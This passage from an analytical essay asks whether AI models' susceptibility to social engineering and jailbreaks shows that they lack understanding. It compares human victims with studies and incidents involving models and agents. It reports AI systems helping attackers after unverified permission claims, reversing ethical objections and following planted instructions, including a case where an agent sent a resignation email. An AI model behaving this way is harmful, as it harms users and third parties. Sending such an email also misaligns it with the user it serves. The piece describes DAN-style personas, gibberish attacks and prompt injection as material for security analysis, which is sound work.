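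With more reasoning, the models were less likely to accept the preselected product, a change seen mostly in the larger models, and more likely to follow the social cue, a change seen mostly in the smaller ones. A shopper can accept a preselected product without paying attention to the preselection, but has to take in a social cue before treating it as a reason.

Knowledge seems to help models resist in some cases. Researchers at the University of Arizona repeated false statements to seven older models over long conversations. All seven were more easily misled on obscure topics, as Kelley reports in *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. The nurses who knew Valium differed from the nurses who had never heard of Astroten in much the same way. A critic can fairly take this as evidence that giving in sometimes reflects a gap in knowledge. But the gap is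 in knowledge of a particular topic, and the researchers tested whether models would accept false facts, not whether they would break a rule.

### The same tricks for people and models

Most of these studies compare new results for models with old results for people. Rerunning a classic experiment on a model makes the comparison closer but creates other problems. *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks* (2026) describes a variation of Stanley Milgram's experiment with 11 open models. Milgram's study is so famous that a model's training data may well include descriptions of it. As in Orne and Evans's experiments with people, there may also be good reason to assume that nobody will get hurt.

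Research on manipulative web design comes closer to a fair test, because people and models can visit the same pages. For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added misleading features to 55 real shopping and consumer websites. They then had 29 people and five AI agents, which operate a browser for a user, carry out tasks on these sites. Most of the people did not realise the researchers had added anything.

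*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on the same websites, tasks and 16 manipulative designs it had used to test AI agents. People and agents had trouble with the same designs. Both avoided the trap less than half the time when a site ticked a box in advance, used confusing wording or hid important information, but more than 85% of the time when it tried to shame them into a choice or displayed fake signs of popularity.

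This supports the parity argument better than a comparison of odds ratios does, because people and agents faced the same tricks and tasks. But they may have failed for different reasons. A person in a hurry may not see a ticked box, while an agent may register the box and treat it as part of the order. The features that worked best also relied more on concealment than on persuasion, and no developer had trained the agents to refuse the purchases, so the results are closer to evidence about small print than about jailbreaks.

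Measuring a model's understanding separately from its compliance tests the inference more directly. *Under the Influence: Evaluating and Improving LLM Vigilance in Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports on six leading models that worked with an adviser who was sometimes malicious. All six were susceptible to bad advice. But when the researchers asked the models about the adviser's intentions, the answers were accurate enough to rule out misjudgment as the cause, and the researchers blamed a naive readiness to trust. Some of the tax employees in the 2004 test likewise doubted the caller but changed their passwords anyway. The researchers' questions may have prompted a judgment that the models would not have made unasked, so the models may have been able to recognize the adviser's intentions without doing so when they acted.

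## AI agents as the targets of fraud, since 2025

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, so an agent that is tricked can cause harm directly by sending an email, spending money or resetting a password. A chatbot that is tricked produces text, and the harm depends on what somebody does with it. Con artists have long targeted people who can do the things agents do, such as help-desk technicians, refund clerks and personal assistants, and companies now give some of those jobs to models.

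Handling password requests is harder in one way than handling requests for bomb-making instructions, which a chatbot can refuse no matter who asks. A help desk has to grant most requests for a new password, because most people who ask have lost theirs. An impostor's request may be word for word the same as a customer's, so an AI agent could understand it perfectly and still be unable to tell from the words alone whether to grant it.

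In Project Vend, an experiment Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and a few free items, including a tungsten cube. Someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly every customer was an employee. Claude agreed and announced that it would drop the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

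Most of this was wheedling rather than fraud, and Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. Claude could apparently follow the argument against the discounts but did not keep acting on it. It may still have understood the argument, since plenty of people resolve to stop lending money to a friend, for reasons they can explain, and then lend it again. Their example is a reply to critics who might say that agreeing is easy and that a shopkeeper who really understood would have changed the prices for good.

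### Two help desks

On 11 August 2023 a hacker phoned the help desk that a contractor, Cognizant, ran for Clorox, the American bleach maker. Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025, and The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* gives Clorox's account of the calls. According to Clorox, the caller posed as an employee and asked for a new password for Okta, a service that controls access to company systems. The help-desk worker told the caller to connect to the company's private network first. The caller claimed to have no password for that either, and the worker reset both.

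Over several calls that day, the hacker also got the desk to reset the employee's multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity a system asks for after a password, and to change the phone number that received login codes. The hacker then took over the account of a colleague in IT security the same way. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million. These are still allegations, but Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a California judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation and let most of the case go ahead.

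Meta built an AI support assistant for Instagram users who could not get into their accounts. Hackers gave it the username of an account they wanted and asked it to link a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which let the hackers set a new password. They briefly defaced the Obama White House account, among others, according to Krebs on Security (2026). According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May and affected 20,225 people.

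Both tricks used simple stories. The caller pretended to be an employee, the Instagram hackers pretended to own an account, and both asked for something the desk existed to provide. The Instagram hackers also made their internet connection appear to come from near the victim's home. The assistant seems to have relied on location in deciding whom to help, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). An eighteenth-century judge might have classed the faked location as a false token and the phone call as a bare lie.

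The Instagram trick was hardly a jailbreak, because Meta had built the assistant to help people reset their passwords. Willison (2026) thought it barely counted as prompt injection either, and blamed Meta for letting a support bot hand over an account in one step.

The missing check was a task for help-desk workers at Clorox and for software behind the assistant at Meta. Clorox's rules required the workers to use a verification tool called MyID or, if it was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Clorox says they did neither. Meta's software should have compared the new email address with the one on file. In a letter to the Maine authorities, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, Meta maintains that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path".

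If that is right, the assistant was like a clerk who passes a form to a back office that is supposed to reject bad forms. The clerk's mistake, if it was one, is weak evidence about whether the clerk understands what an account is or why it matters who owns it.

Even a more perceptive assistant might not have caught the hackers from the conversation. Their request was not suspicious in itself, since people who have lost access to their old email need to supply a new address. Meta could not fully separate hackers from owners afterwards either. Its figure of 20,225 counts people whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts hackers had probably entered, but Meta says the rightful owners may have made some of the logins.

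The help desk had better clues, because in a single day the same supposed employee reported two lost passwords and two problems with multi-factor authentication, and asked for a new phone number. Each request is ordinary, but granting all of them gives the caller control of the account's security checks. A worker who took all the calls and noticed nothing may not have considered their combined effect, which would be closer to a failure of understanding than anything Meta reported about its assistant. If different people took the calls, each may have seen only an ordinary request.

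Meta fixed the system around the model. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports that Meta switched the assistant off and removed the code that let it reset accounts. Meta also cancelled the links that hackers had obtained. At Clorox the rule already existed, so the obvious remedy was to get people to follow it. Slashdot's *Clorox Sues Its 'Service Desk' Vendor For Simply Giving Out Passwords* quotes Clorox's complaint that the workers were "not adequately trained". More training might have helped, though phishing lessons made little difference to the hospital employees in San Diego.

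Clorox's lawyers wrote that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy", stressing how simple the trick was because that makes the contractor look worse. Maxie Reynolds, a specialist in social engineering, told Reuters that a fair judgment would need the full transcripts. But if the hackers only had to ask, Reynolds said, "that's not social engineering" and the workers were negligent, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). The Massachusetts judges of 1809 would have agreed. Clorox's outside counsel also accused Cognizant of "reckless disregard", the phrase Senator Baucus had used about the tax agency. In both cases, the accusers blamed poor training and a lack of care.

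Cognizant and Meta defended themselves in nearly the same way. Cognizant said that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of services, which it had "reasonably performed", and that Clorox's own security was inept. Meta said the assistant had done its job and something else had failed. Both companies had obvious reasons to say so. Among outside observers, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, came closest to blaming the model itself. He told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and, like them, vulnerable to persuasion and trickery.

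None of these observers said that the help-desk workers or the assistant didn't know what a password was for. The number of stolen Instagram accounts also adds little to the case against the assistant's understanding. If one missing check let all the hackers in, the 20,000 successes are mostly the same piece of evidence repeated. They do show why a fault in an AI agent can do more harm than a fault in a person, since every customer who opens a chat uses the same assistant.

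### Taking the user's word for it

A coding agent works for whoever opens it, and that person may be a criminal. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's security research group, described prompt logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed, from coding tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that the attackers usually got the model to comply by simply telling it that they were allowed to do the work, and that they did not use sophisticated tricks.

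Many attackers claimed to own the machines they were targeting. Others called the job a capture-the-flag contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. Some split the work into harmless-looking pieces, as the Chinese group that used Claude had done. Simply claiming permission is about the weakest form of false authority, because it lacks even a title like the one used by the man who phoned Hofling's nurses.

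In one set of logs, an operator was using an AI to run a bulk-mail platform with tens of millions of records. The AI first distinguished cleaning up a company's own mailing list from writing to people who had never signed up, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own site. Without any proof, the AI reversed itself and decided that "the ethical question evaporates". The datasets were named after other products, but the AI explained this away by suggesting that someone had chosen those labels when exporting the data.

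The AI had explained what was wrong with the plan before approving it, so the approval is poor evidence that it never understood the objection. The volunteers who spent a week texting a chatbot made similar excuses for its odd behaviour. A critic could still say that an AI that understood the situation well would have noticed that the names contradicted the operator's story. That criticism is much better than inferring a lack of understanding merely from the fact that the AI was fooled, because it is based on specific evidence that the AI had and explained away.

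A user who claimed to be testing the defences of a home network got another model to build a tool for flooding computers with traffic. The model began to object when signs appeared that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The user insisted that these were only virtual machines. The model kept objecting, but it had already supplied the basic tool.

Talos studied attackers who were careless enough to expose their logs, and its findings don't include a compliance rate or cover honest users who say the same things. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Nick Biasini of Talos said models are "in a tough spot" because they have to help people who look for security flaws for a living. A professional tester normally has a contract naming the systems to attack, which a colleague could ask to see. A model that has only the user's word must either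 believe some liars or turn away honest testers.

### The AI tool at Binance

Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. They deceived at least one person and used an AI tool, but there is no public evidence that they deceived the tool. The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded tampered software. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already identified the engineer's colleagues. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, claiming to represent a company that did not exist.

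*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive. The fraudsters also shared a social media account with personal photos and videos, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026). By the time they asked the engineer to download a coding test, which contained malicious code, the request probably seemed routine.

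On 20 October the hackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the new thing was that the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI". He said of the other steps that "none of it required a model", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

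The hackers may have had to mislead the tool, or it may simply have carried out commands because they came from an employee's computer, in which case it was not fooled. An identity check of the kind missing at Clorox and Meta might not have helped, because the computer really was an employee's.

Segal also doubted that the engineer could have spotted the fraud. A coding interview normally involves writing code, running it and downloading other people's software, he said, and anyone who offers a reliable way to spot a fake one "is guessing". He advised engineers to run unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. That would stop the attack even if the engineer noticed nothing wrong.

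### Planning for an agent to be fooled

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering. Early attackers could put a direct order to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed it. As models became better at ignoring such orders, attackers began to surround the orders with plausible stories.

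OpenAI describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. Its pretext is a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, and it mixes ordinary office tasks with a request to look up an employee's name and address. It then falsely claims that the reader's AI assistant is fully authorised to submit these details to a compliance system. In testing, the email worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

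The 50% figure applies to one email and one user instruction, which encouraged ChatGPT to read widely and check every relevant source. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. It gives no figure for human assistants who received a similar email, so the test shows that the model fell for the kind of trick used on people, but not whether people would have fallen for it as often.

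OpenAI thinks filters for malicious text usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting one is like spotting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. It therefore compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to get around them by lying about a missing refund or making threats, so a separate system limits how much the worker can give away.

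Limiting how much an agent can refund without a supervisor can reduce losses more than improving its judgment. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 false claims for $2,000 each, and the agent falls for 2% of them. The company loses $40,000. Training that halves the agent's error rate would save $20,000. A limit of $100 per claim would save $38,000 even if the agent made as many mistakes as before, provided the supervisor isn't fooled as well.

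The cap also makes honest customers with larger claims wait. If the agent never made a mistake, that wait would serve no purpose. Caps on human staff also protect against theft and typing errors, but OpenAI argues for them as a protection against deception, which makes sense only if even a good agent will sometimes be fooled.

Fraudsters can also keep trying. An agent that falls for each attempt 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of falling for at least one of 50 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Making the agent more perceptive lowers this chance, but a company facing a patient attacker still needs a cap unless the agent is extremely perceptive.

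Employers cap the refunds that even experienced clerks can give, and nobody takes the cap as proof that a clerk doesn't understand refunds. Needing a cap doesn't prove that an AI agent lacks understanding either, though a cap would be just as sensible for a machine that understood nothing. Some security writers object to comparing models with staff at all.

OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one may be impractical or too expensive. If that expectation is correct, being fooled is at least weak evidence of lower intelligence. OpenAI can accept this and still plan for a very capable agent to be fooled occasionally.

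In ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for places where an outsider's text could lead to a dangerous action. Its Safe Url system is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The user often knows whether they meant to send it when the agent doesn't. But users can get into the habit of ignoring warnings, as Troy Hunt did when his password manager didn't fill in his login details.

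A limit also has to be one that whoever might be fooled cannot remove or skip. The hackers who took over Instagram accounts said their method failed when the owner had turned on multi-factor authentication, so this second check stopped them even after the assistant had let them through the first. Clorox's employees had multi-factor authentication too, but the help desk could switch it to a new device or phone number on request. Clorox's procedures also called for an email to the employee and the employee's manager after every reset, which might have exposed the hacker within minutes. The help-desk worker was supposed to send those emails and, according to Clorox, never did.

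## Whether the human comparison defeats the inference

A company can limit what its AI agent can do, as OpenAI does, without deciding whether the agent understands anything. Other writers have addressed that question, and they use examples of people who have been fooled to support opposite conclusions.

### Iblis on the human race

Scott Alexander's *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?* (2025), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is a fictional podcast debate between God and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, about whether human beings are intelligent. Iblis makes the same complaints about humans that critics make about language models. When God boasts of a gifted mathematician, Iblis replies that people can solve the kinds of problem they met at school but are lost when the same mathematics comes up in a new form. He also says that a little training by divine commandment gets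 people to say the right thing in front of the cameras, but that their morality "breaks down even slightly outside the training distribution".

Turning to jailbreaks, Iblis says that people comply with malicious requests about ten times as often when an authority figure seems to approve, and that the variety of tricks that work on them "defies any explanation beyond an inability to generalize moral principles". The tenfold figure is part of the satire. When visitors at Twente asked for office keys, claiming authority made no significant difference.

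Alexander leaves readers to see that Iblis's reasoning is bad and that the same reasoning about models is no better. Written out, this is a parity argument about many tricks instead of one:

1. Suppose that whoever falls for many different tricks cannot generalise moral principles.
2. Some people fall for many different tricks.
3. Then those people cannot generalise moral principles.
4. But some of them can.
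5. So the supposition is false.

A satirist can leave lines 2 and 4 unstated, but the argument works only if the same individuals fall for many different tricks and can still generalise moral principles. Iblis treats humans as a single creature, but the men who obeyed Milgram were not the people who gave away their office keys. Most experimenters tried only one trick on each person, whereas a single language model faces every trick people think of. In the San Diego phishing study, few employees clicked on four or more of the fake emails.

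A critic can argue from the variety of jailbreaks. Suppose ten different tricks succeed, and each success is weak evidence, like the fake bank call in the invented clinic, multiplying the odds that the victim lacks understanding by 1.3. If the successes were independent, together they would multiply those odds by nearly 14. They probably aren't, since one weakness may allow several tricks to work, and the tricks that failed would lower the odds. Still, the variety of jailbreaks is better evidence than any single one, and the satire doesn't rebut it.

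Alexander also gives no evidence for line 4, and a pessimistic reader could agree with Iblis. Human failings, however many, would not show that models understand anything.

Iblis tells his victim that everyone else considered the matter and decided it was fine. God defends humanity by objecting that "you're lying to the biological intelligence here", and points out that universal agreement is some evidence. Cialdini defended people's shortcuts in much the same way. This defence also works for a model that believes a false story about a security contest. It works less well when the user tells no plausible lie and just asks the model to play a villain with no rules.

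### Weighing one norm against another

The philosopher Raphaël Millière also compares models with human victims, but thinks the comparison counts against the models. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) starts from three norms that developers train models to follow: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A model sometimes can't satisfy all three. For example, helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness when a user claims to be a professor and asks for a detailed description of a realistic catastrophe for an ethics class.

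People can resolve such conflicts by deliberating. Millière borrows an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which keeping a promise would mean failing to prevent a serious accident. The promise is a reason to act, but preventing the accident is a stronger one, and someone who weighs the two can work out what to do. Millière argues that training on people's preferences gives a model only a collection of dispositions, and that the wording of the prompt determines which one the model acts on.

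Millière rejects another explanation, that models play the grandmother who describes making napalm because they know too little about the world to see how absurd the story is. He rejects it partly because some successful stories are not absurd. A student who wants to rehearse one side of a hateful debate might really exist, and helping would conflict with avoiding hate speech even if the whole story were true. Models can also recognise the grandmother story as strange when asked about it directly. And a far-fetched story usually isn't enough to make a jailbreak work.

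The debate example is the most convincing because it contains no lie for the model to detect. The point about direct questions shows only that the model has the knowledge, and a critic could say that knowledge matters little if it never affects the decision. But Millière has given a reason to think that a jailbroken model may fully understand the request but misjudge it.

Millière says that genuine deliberation about norms requires at least four things:

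1. reliably detecting conflicts between norms, even in unfamiliar situations;
2. accurately assessing how relevant and how strong each norm is, given how soon, how severe and how widespread the consequences could be;
3. resolving the conflict in a principled way, by explicitly weighing the considerations;
4. behaving consistently with the result.

People fail at every stage. Some of the hurried theology students did not see that they had a moral decision to make. About half of Hofling's compliant nurses noticed the overdose but gave the doctor's word too much weight. Milgram's businessman muttered that they should stop and then obeyed to the end. If the capacity to deliberate required meeting all four conditions every time, these people would not have it.

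Millière answers the objection that humans fall for such tricks too. People have the capacity, he argues, but haste, stress or a heavy workload can stop them from using it, and AI systems do not face the same constraints. His claim about people is reasonable, but his claim about AI systems is less secure, since researchers have weakened models' refusals just by padding the prompt with dummy text, which looks rather like a heavy workload. Millière adds that human fallibility is no reason to accept fallibility in machines, just as we want self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers. That is a good argument about safety, but it doesn't bear on whether the models understand.

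The reply also depends on people being much harder to trick than models. Millière finds it hard to imagine people falling for the jailbreaks in the paper, but people are poor judges of how easily people are tricked, as the Dutch survey about office keys suggested.

Millière also says that highly trained people, such as senior officials who handle national security secrets, are "remarkably resilient" to social engineering, but cites no evidence. None of the experiments on people tested such officials. People with comparable expertise do not seem remarkably resilient. Kevin Mitnick fooled security staff, Troy Hunt gave away his password, and training barely reduced clicks at the San Diego hospitals. Senior officials may well do better, but they also work behind guards, assistants and rules about who may see what, which would stop many tricks whatever the official believed. The nurses who knew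 Valium and could consult colleagues support Millière better, though their knowledge and colleagues may have helped them more than any skill in weighing norms.

Millière concluded, mainly from tests of DeepSeek's R1, that better general reasoning doesn't automatically make a model deliberate reliably about norms. R1 sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. In another case it refused, but had already set out the dangerous information while reasoning about whether to provide it. OpenAI's o1 did better than an earlier OpenAI model on one set of strong jailbreaks but still failed against 28% of them.

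Later results partly support this. Persuasion still raised compliance in the three reasoning models of the second Wharton study. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of agents that encounter planted instructions, found that the instructions compromised 19.6% of the attacked runs on average and that newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. The rate was 26.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. If resisting a trick showed understanding, GPT-5-Nano would understand the most of the three, but it may just have been worse at carrying out the planted instructions.

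Millière's claim that a determined attacker can get harmful answers from any model relatively easily now looks weaker. Fixed jailbreak templates like the DAN persona have almost stopped working on Anthropic's recent models. Millière could reply that developers have only patched the old tricks. The models that identified flattery in their reasoning are therefore better evidence, since doing so is at least a step towards the first condition. Millière also thought it promising that OpenAI had begun training models to reason about its written safety policies. The diagnosis and the verdict may therefore apply only to one way of training models.

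### At the drive-through window

In "Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks", a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore earlier instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but Schneier and Raghavan say that language models do the equivalent.

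Schneier and Raghavan think several layers of context protect people from being fooled. A worker notices what a customer looks and sounds like, considers who is asking, and knows what is appropriate in the job. If something feels wrong, an "interruption reflex" makes the worker stop and think, and perhaps ask the boss. They argue that a model reduces all of this to text and just makes the decision. They conclude that models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery, groupthink and false urgency that "wouldn't fool a third-grader".

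Schneier and Raghavan did not try the same trick on children and models, and their essay gives no compliance rates for either. Flattery, popular opinion and deadlines swayed the models in the second Wharton study, but adults give in to them too, as Cialdini describes in his book.

Schneier and Raghavan concede that people "are fooled and manipulated all the time", and they mention the man who phoned fast-food restaurants pretending to be a policeman. Yet they give someone who poses as an auditor or a bank manager at the window to get the contents of the cash drawer "only a slim chance of success". They may be right about this case, but they offer no figures.

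Researchers who tested people and AI agents on the same manipulative web pages have reported different gaps in how often the two are fooled. *DECEPTICON* (2025) reports that deceptive designs misled 200 human participants 31.0% of the time on specially built pages and 33.4% of the time on pages from real sites, but misled the agents more than 70% of the time. Guo and colleagues found almost no difference between people, who avoided 67.5% of the traps, and the best of their five agents, which avoided 68.3%.

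*DECEPTICON* supports Schneier and Raghavan better, but it also found that the designs worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more. This counts against the view that falling for a trick shows a lack of understanding, unless larger models understand less. The gap between agents and people is also modest evidence. If we knew only that a trick had worked, and the victim was beforehand equally likely to be a person or an agent, the odds would be a little over two to one that it was an agent.

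Some models may not be especially gullible. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents buy and sell, the leading models largely resisted false authority, social proof and alarming claims about competitors. Some smaller models paid more money to manipulative sellers. The study did not test people for comparison.

Schneier and Raghavan are more cautious about the causes of these failures than about comparing models to third-graders. They describe models' overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, and say that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in how models work. They also note that a chatbot will say no when asked whether a fast-food worker should give a customer all the money. But the chatbot doesn't know whether it is really working at a restaurant or answering a hypothetical question, which a human worker can tell from the surroundings.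 On this account, the model knows the rule but lacks information about its own situation.

### A human weakness or a technical flaw

In a December 2025 post about its defences for ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an AI agent, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this comparison misleading. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a flaw in the design of language models, which can't reliably tell a user's instructions from those planted by an attacker. People can learn to spot scams, but OpenAI has to fix its software. According to The Decoder, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable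 for agents to fall for scams because people do.

The Decoder is right that a user can't repair the model, and a company shouldn't excuse a fault by pointing out that people have it too. But the comparison doesn't have to be an excuse, since a few months later OpenAI used it to argue for limiting what an agent can do, which is OpenAI's own responsibility. The contrast between weaknesses and flaws is also less clear than it looks, because limited attention is part of how people work and training does little to change it.

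The objection doesn't apply to most jailbreaks, because the model is right about whose instructions it is reading. For prompt injection, though, The Decoder describes a case that a critic could fairly say shows a gap in understanding. OpenAI's automated testing found an attack that hid instructions in an email. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. It could write the letter but didn't recognize that its user didn't want one. Employees who obey a fake helpdesk caller are also wrong about who is giving the instructions, but the caller claims to be a colleague. Few of them would follow instructions they came across in a stranger's email while doing something else.

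### What a failure can show

Psychologists have long had to interpret failures by minds unlike their own. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains that they separate competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. This suggests that they expected the object to fall and that poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew.

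A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers never learn to talk, possibly because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so anatomy probably doesn't fully explain the difference from human children.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. For example, tiny changes to a photograph can make an image-recognition program label a cat as a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers designed the changes to work through a simulated human retina, the cat looked somewhat like a dog to people too, and they often called it one if they saw it only briefly.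 Another program labelled a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from a few of the program's labels for such images, they tended to pick the same one as the program more often than chance would predict. But none of the three adjustments seemed likely to explain why nine programs did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

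A fair comparison with jailbreaks would put people under the same limits as the machines. The deceiver would reach them only through text, and they would have no memory of earlier conversations, nobody to call and no way to tell whether the request was real. The volunteers who spent a week texting an AI partner come closest to these conditions because they never saw or heard it, but they could still have consulted a friend.

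Firestone wrote mostly about images, but Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They complain that researchers seldom say a model can be competent and still fail, though they readily say that success doesn't prove competence. In one comparison, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When the prompt included a few examples, models did as well as people or better.

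*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human tendencies into a model too easily, and "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's term, is dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls a related mistake "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* explains as judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do. The remarkably resilient officials and the third-grader who sees through flattery both seem to be examples of that inflated idea.

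Millière's work with Charles Rathkopf is in tension with his argument about jailbreaks. If a failure doesn't always show that a competence is missing, then a successful jailbreak doesn't show that a model is unable to deliberate. Millière can answer that he also bases his argument on how developers train models. But evidence from inside the models would be better, and some now exists.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes a model's signal that a request is harmful from its signal to refuse. To find the first signal, researchers average the model's internal activity over many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The difference gives a direction, and they can measure how strongly a new prompt pushes the activity that way. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas strengthening the refusal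 signal tended to make them refuse without changing whether they judged the instructions harmful.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the refusal and harmfulness signals during successful jailbreaks of small open models. The DAN persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. Requests reworded by another program suppressed only the harmfulness signal, yet the model complied even though the refusal signal stayed active, so these signals evidently don't determine what a model will do. Once the model began to answer, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for the persona and the reworded requests, and more weakly for the code.

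The inference from susceptibility to a lack of understanding therefore looks wrong for the DAN persona, at least if "understand" means recognising that a request is harmful. The critics have a better case with the disguised code, because the model did not register the harm as it read the request. Neither result proves much about understanding in a deeper sense, since a system can register something without understanding it, as a smoke alarm does with smoke.

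Chua and colleagues also retrained two models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would rise together, and attacks then succeeded less than a quarter as often. This suggests that part of the problem had been a weak link between recognising harm and refusing. But the retraining also taught the models directly to refuse harmful requests, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Crude tricks and gibberish

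The difference most people notice is that very crude tricks can work on a model. This may help critics, for the same reason that the town hall offer in the invented clinic revealed more than the fake bank call. But how crude a trick is depends on what the victim can see. A man in a toy police hat wouldn't pass as an officer at the drive-through window, but he might by telephone. Falling for a story that makes no sense even as text bears on a model's understanding, but if the story is crude only because of things the model can't see or check, the circumstances are to blame.

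*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that instructions planted on web pages succeeded more than three times as often when they appeared as buttons as when they appeared as links. An agent that responded only to an instruction's meaning would follow both equally often. But people may well prefer buttons too, so without a human comparison this finding is weak evidence that the agents lack understanding.

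Other attacks would not work on any human, such as the strings of gibberish that made several chatbots answer harmful requests. Gibberish has no meaning, so it can't give the model a false belief, and it works less like a lie than like a drug. If someone gave away a password under sedation, we would not conclude that they had never understood what passwords were for. Models evidently process text in an unhuman way, but Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that an unhuman way of doing something can't be a competent one. An attack like this is better treated as a circumstance that interferes with the model's performance than as evidence that it lacks understanding, though it remains a serious fault in a product.

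The prompt injections that lost most of their power when researchers changed only their style are harder to excuse, because nothing had disabled those models. They seem to have relied on the style of the text to decide whose instructions to follow, much as a bank clerk might obey anyone in a good suit. That clerk may know exactly what a bank transfer is but has a poor grasp of who is entitled to order one. This difference bears most directly on understanding, and it casts doubt on whether models know who is speaking.

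Attackers can also retry on a model without limit, so a single success after thousands of attempts says little about what it understood.

### Asking the boss

Schneier and Raghavan say that a drive-through worker can ask the boss, while a model will just decide for itself. Consulting someone probably helps, and it may have helped the nurses who were familiar with Valium.

A model can consult someone only if its developer has given it someone to consult. After OpenAI updated it, the Atlas agent recognised the email about resigning and asked the user what to do. A chatbot talking to a jailbreaker has only the jailbreaker to ask, so its failure to consult anyone else is due to its circumstances.

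Even when there is someone to ask, people have to judge whether to ask, and they are not very good at it. In the tax agency's 2007 test, few employees checked whether the caller was genuine, although the agency had staff whose job was to answer that question.

### Recognising a trick and falling for it

A model may fall for a trick that it can identify when someone asks. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) had models rank seven products, jobs or homes. They added a true but pointless statement to one description, such as that a product did not contain "blizyester", a substance they had invented. They then gave the models a fake search result that linked blizyester to harm. Several models moved the blizyester-free product up the ranking to protect the user.

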